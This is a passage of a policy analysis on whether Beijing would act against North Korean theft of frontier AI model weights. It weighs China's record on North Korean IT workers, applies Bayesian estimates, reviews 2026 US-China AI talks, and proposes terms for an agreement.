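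The fourth step also looks right. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Two months later Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI altogether (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

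A new agreement wouldn't cancel China's existing duties, though. An IT worker in Shenyang who stole weights would still be a North Korean earning income in China, and Resolution 2397 would still require China to send that person home. The agreement would add a weak duty to a strong one that China already neglects.

The fifth step is the doubtful one, because it assumes that Beijing acts according to how strongly the law binds it. Beijing seems to leave the IT workers alone because they do China little harm and expelling them would offend Pyongyang. The record is good evidence that a legal duty alone won't make China act, but much weaker evidence about what China would do if it had reasons of its own.

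### Would stolen weights matter more to Beijing?

Beijing might treat weight theft differently. The IT workers take money from hundreds of employers, most of whom lose a salary and some time. No single loss is big enough for an American president to raise with Xi Jinping. The theft of a frontier model would be one large event with a known victim, and Washington would very likely raise it at the highest level. China could also respond by handing over or expelling one team, which would offend Pyongyang less than shutting down the whole IT worker business.

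China does sometimes police crimes that mainly hurt Americans. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), China's official list of results from Xi's visit to Washington, reports that Chinese and American agencies had jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects in the two countries.

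But the drug cases were easier for Beijing in two ways. As far as anyone has reported, the suspects didn't work for a friendly government. And in exchange for China's help on drugs, Trump had halved a fentanyl-related tariff after meeting Xi in October 2025. China has received no comparable offer for expelling North Korean programmers, so nobody knows whether it would accept one.

The record also covers programmers, a banker and currency traders, whereas a theft of weights would more likely need hackers. The published notifications name no hacker living in China, so there is no public case of China being notified of one and failing to act. But the hackers belong to North Korea's main intelligence agency, and Pyongyang would surely mind losing them more than losing a few web developers.

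### How far should the record move a reader?

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this. It starts with a reader's estimate before looking at the record and adjusts it by how well the record fits each possibility:

Chance that Beijing would act = p × r ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × s]

Here *p* is the reader's starting estimate of the probability that Beijing would act against a theft of weights. *r* is the probability of seeing the record of the IT workers if Beijing were willing to act against such a theft, and *s* is the probability of seeing it if Beijing were not. The values below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

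Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and thinks the record is 60 percent likely if Beijing would act and 90 percent likely if it would not:

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40%

That is a modest fall. *r* can be as high as 60 percent because a government that took weight theft very seriously might still ignore freelance programmers. China also rarely announces what it does, so the public record might look much the same even if it had done more.

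A reader who thinks Beijing treats all North Korean computer crime alike would choose a lower *r*. At 30 percent, the chance falls to 25 percent:

0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%

The starting estimate matters at least as much as the record does:

| Starting estimate that Beijing would act | After the record, if r is 60% | After the record, if r is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 8% |
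| 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 80% | 73% | 57% |

The unanswered notifications are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Other governments gave China information on at least five traders, four delegations and the banker Yu Pu Ung. A single decision in Beijing not to respond to such information, or not to tell foreigners about any response, would explain all ten cases. Treating them as independent, with *r* at 60 percent, would wrongly take a reader from even odds to below 2 percent.

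### Four possible thefts

Both the starting estimate and the value of *r* should depend on what the thieves took. The explanations of why Beijing tolerates the workers predict different things in different cases:

| If Beijing tolerates the workers because… | Weights from an American company | Weights from a Chinese company | Weights with dangerous abilities | Weights barely better than free ones |
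|---|---|---|---|---|
| it can't find them | It acts if someone warns it in time | It acts, because the victim can call the police | It acts if someone warns it in time | It probably never hears of the theft |
| it wants influence over Pyongyang | It complains privately at most | It acts quietly | It acts quietly if the danger outweighs the offence | It does nothing |
| it rejects enforcement led by Washington | It turns down American requests | It acts without needing any request | It acts alone or through the UN | It ignores requests |
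| it keeps them as a bargaining chip | It acts for a price | It acts without asking for anything | It acts, perhaps for a price | It has little to sell |
| the losses fall on foreigners | It does nothing | It acts | It acts if China is also at risk | It does nothing |

The table leaves out local profit because that explanation makes the same prediction in every case. Few officials in Liaoning would earn anything from a theft of weights, so officials there would have little reason to obstruct the police.

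North Korean theft of weights from an American company would most resemble the existing cases, because the victim would be foreign, the request for help would come from Washington, and the suspects would matter to Pyongyang. The two explanations that best fit China's toleration of the IT workers are that it gives China influence over North Korea and that it does China little harm. Both predict that Beijing would do little about the theft. China probably wouldn't act in time to prevent the loss, and may not act visibly at all.

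Stolen weights would also tempt Beijing in a way that an IT worker's stolen salary does not. If Chinese police raided a flat in Dandong and seized computers holding the weights, China would have a copy of an American frontier model. It might arrest the thieves and keep the weights.

The American company might therefore not want Chinese help. When the two governments were planning AI talks in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that such a channel would probably involve intellectual property theft. Semafor reported in the same article that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its model Mythos. A company that won't let a think tank use its model is unlikely to want the Chinese police to have the weights. Even if North Korea already has them, the company may prefer that China not get them too.

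If the weights were stolen from **a Chinese company**, every explanation in the table predicts that Beijing would act. The closest precedent is the reported arrest in 2025 of an IT worker who had allegedly stolen Chinese military secrets. A leading AI company's unpublished model may not be a military secret, but Beijing treats AI as a national priority, and the company's managers would know which ministry to report the theft to.

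The evidence is thin. It is mainly one reported arrest, and there is no known Chinese response to the IT workers who tricked a hospital network into hiring them. Beijing would also have reason to handle a weight theft quietly to spare Pyongyang embarrassment, so outsiders might never learn of its response. China would still very probably act against such a theft, and the record of the IT workers should barely change that estimate, since their victims were mostly foreign.

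Beijing would have its own reasons to stop the theft of a model that might help its user break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Disease crosses borders easily, and North Korea's hackers have already targeted at least one Chinese company. If North Korea sold a copy of the model to a criminal gang, Chinese people could be among the gang's victims.

Beijing would first have to believe that the model was dangerous. Much of the evidence would come from the American company or government, and Chinese officials may suspect either of exaggerating. The company might also hesitate to explain exactly what the model can do.

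Beijing voted for sanctions against North Korea's nuclear weapons but now seems prepared to live with them. This suggests that fear of a North Korean capability leads Beijing to act, but only to a limited extent. Beijing would have to sacrifice much less to stop one theft of model weights than to end the nuclear programme, so it might do more to prevent the theft.

A theft from a leading American company would usually fall into this category too, because the most capable models are also very good at hacking. Beijing would then have to choose between its indifference to American losses and its fear of what North Korea might do. A reader could reasonably put the odds of either choice near even.

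Few thieves would take much trouble to steal a model only slightly better than the free ones, and China would have almost no reason to pursue those who did. Chinese companies publish the weights of many strong models, and Beijing promotes such open AI abroad (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). North Korea can download these models.

A stolen frontier model gradually moves into this last category. The best published Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so if Beijing learns of a theft a year late, free models may already match the stolen one.

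### What Washington and Beijing said about AI in 2026

The talks started with a concern close to theft. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In Semafor's account he was more specific, saying the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

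Taken literally, that excludes North Korea. The Reconnaissance General Bureau is a state agency, and the IT delegations answer to ministries and party offices, so neither is a non-state actor. A criminal gang that bought stolen weights from North Korea would be one.

Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue and spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He didn't repeat Bessent's point about who might get hold of the models. Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the May summit ended without a signed agreement on AI.

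The later statements are mostly about accidents, misuse and human control:

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Could it cover a theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | The US proposes that each side report AI incidents serious enough to be national security events | Yes, if both sides count a theft as an incident |
| 24 September | Xi tells Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI | Perhaps, once someone misuses the stolen model |
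| 26 September | Both governments announce an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Perhaps, since neither defines an incident |
| 10 November | Bessent expects the two sides to share ways of testing models and keeping humans in command | Only through the alert channel |
| 19 November | Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Not directly |
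| 19 and 20 November | The leaders reportedly agree on "minimum guardrails", and Bessent describes agreement on human involvement in military decisions | No |

Xi's remark about misuse comes from the Chinese account of the talks, which Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. The remark is the closest Chinese wording to stolen weights, but "misuse" more naturally refers to what people do with a model than to how they obtained it.

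The September agreement is the most relevant to an emergency. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the American fact sheet calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, but otherwise describes them much as the Chinese list does. Neither government's wording on AI mentions theft, model weights or other countries' hackers. In July, Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the summit's agenda, but it isn't among the eight outcomes China listed.

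The White House said the leaders had also discussed North Korea, but gave no details and didn't link it to AI. But the two governments can name a third country when they agree about it, as they did in September, when both said that Iran must not develop nuclear weapons.

Progress since then has been slow. In early October, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). That agreement doesn't prove that Beijing would respond promptly when the channel is used.

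When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers safety risks and human control but not theft or North Korea. It also reports that Xi praised joint work on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, and said this cooperation could go further on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

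Bessent added the next day that the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The incident channel could still help with a theft. Copying a large model might take less than a day, and a direct line to a senior official would be much faster than sending a file to a ministry. It would also make it hard for Beijing to say later that the warning had gone to the wrong desk. But China already had the files on Yu and the four delegations and still made no visible response, a problem that a faster channel doesn't fix.

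However, Chinese views of AI risk may be changing. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

A thief can run stolen weights without the developer's monitoring or safeguards, so if Beijing means what Xi said about human control, it has a reason to fear theft. But a general concern about safety doesn't commit the Chinese police to act against it.

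### Chips and accusations of copying

American policy gives Beijing reasons not to protect American models. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. US trade representative Jamieson Greer kept those controls out of the September talks, although Beijing has wanted to reopen them more consistently than any other issue, according to Stanciuc. Washington then tightened the controls just before the leaders met in Shenzhen, BigGo Finance reported.

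It must look odd to Beijing that Washington asks China to guard American AI while trying to slow Chinese AI. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that the United States wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that more controls would only make China more self-sufficient. Bessent had given them some support in May, when he said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, and that its lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails.

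American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that in July Bessent threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions.

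Distillation is quite different from weight theft, because a company that distils a model sends it many questions and never obtains the weights, which are the model itself. But if Washington calls both theft, Chinese officials may think a duty to stop weight theft is aimed at their own companies. An agreement would have a better chance if it covered only copying weights by breaking into a system or abusing an employee's access.

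The chip controls could instead give Beijing a reason to cooperate, if Washington were willing to ease them in exchange. If Beijing keeps North Korean workers partly as leverage, better access to chips is the obvious thing to ask for. Greer's position rules out such a trade for now. The controls also make stolen weights more tempting, because a Chinese company that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one.

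### What would an agreement need?

Most existing promises on weight security are about guarding one's own models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to invest in protecting their unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal insiders. Such protection helps prevent theft, but the commitments don't oblige any government to arrest a thief.

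Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival powers share an interest in keeping powerful AI away from rogue actors, as they do with nuclear material. Bessent's idea of a protocol against non-state actors is similar, but it would be more useful against weight theft if it covered all thieves, whichever state they work for.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which China joined in 1989, shows what a fuller duty might look like. If someone steals nuclear material, member states must inform other countries that seem to be affected and help recover it when asked. A state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite that person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. A similar rule for weights would require China to investigate a North Korean suspect instead of just sending the person back to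 North Korea.

The comparison with uranium fails when police try to recover what was stolen, because weights can be copied. A thief no longer has the uranium once police seize it, but police who find a stolen file can't know how many copies exist. An agreement on weights would therefore have to rely much more on acting quickly.

It would also have to let other governments tell whether China had done anything, which the UN resolutions have failed to do for the IT workers. Several terms would help:

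- **A trigger that China doesn't control.** Resolution 2270 leaves it to the host state to determine whom it must expel. An agreement could instead require an inquiry whenever a government supplies certain evidence, such as an address, an account and matching network records.
- **Deadlines.** China might have to confirm a warning within two hours, preserve network records within a day and report what it found within 30 days.
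- **A duty to report even when nothing happened.** If China had to answer, silence would be a breach.
- **Details that others can check.** A reply could say when named people left China, much as Laos's reply to the MSMT did, and list the serial numbers of seized computers.
- **Test requests.** A government could ask for network records that it already partly holds. If the Chinese reply matched the part it knew, it could put more trust in the rest.
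- **Sealed evidence.** Police would have to keep seized computers sealed until experts from both countries had examined them. This can't prove that nobody made a copy beforehand, but it would make copying riskier.

American police would also have to answer Chinese requests about models stolen from Chinese companies, because Xi's insistence on reciprocity suggests that Beijing wouldn't accept one-sided duties.

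Replies could stay confidential between the governments, which would let China act without embarrassing Pyongyang. Journalists and researchers would learn no more than they do now, but that is probably acceptable because the American government needs the answers more than the public does.

Such terms look unlikely soon. In *AI Safety* (2026), Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little agreement before the September summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though the analysts it cited thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

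### Signs to watch

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A joint text that mentioned stolen models, or dropped the word "non-state", would suggest that the two governments had begun to discuss this problem. Another general statement about keeping AI under human control would change little.

China's handling of the people it already knows about would be more informative. Suppose Chinese police announced that they had closed an IT team after a foreign tip. If that were 30 percent likely under a government willing to act against weight theft and 5 percent likely under an unwilling one, a reader who had put the chance of willingness at 40 percent would raise it to 80 percent. One such raid would be much stronger evidence than another year of silence, because silence is common under either kind of government.

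Other developments that should raise the estimate are:

- China arrests Yu Pu Ung, or tells another government that he has left.
- China answers a request through the incident channel, even in an exercise.
- A Chinese court convicts someone of stealing weights from a Chinese AI company, which would show that the police know how to investigate such a case.
- Chinese officials describe North Korean hacking as a threat to China.
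- Washington offers something in return for action on North Korean IT workers, and China accepts.

These should lower it:

- China starts openly admitting North Koreans as programmers.
- A Chinese company turns out to be running weights that North Koreans stole.
- A government warns China about a named hacker living there, and the hacker is still at work a year later.
- The incident channel exists, but Beijing doesn't respond when Washington uses it.

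The warning about a named hacker would be the closest test of how Beijing would treat weight theft, short of an actual theft. Any MSMT government that knows where a hacker lives in China could give that warning now, without waiting for an agreement on AI.
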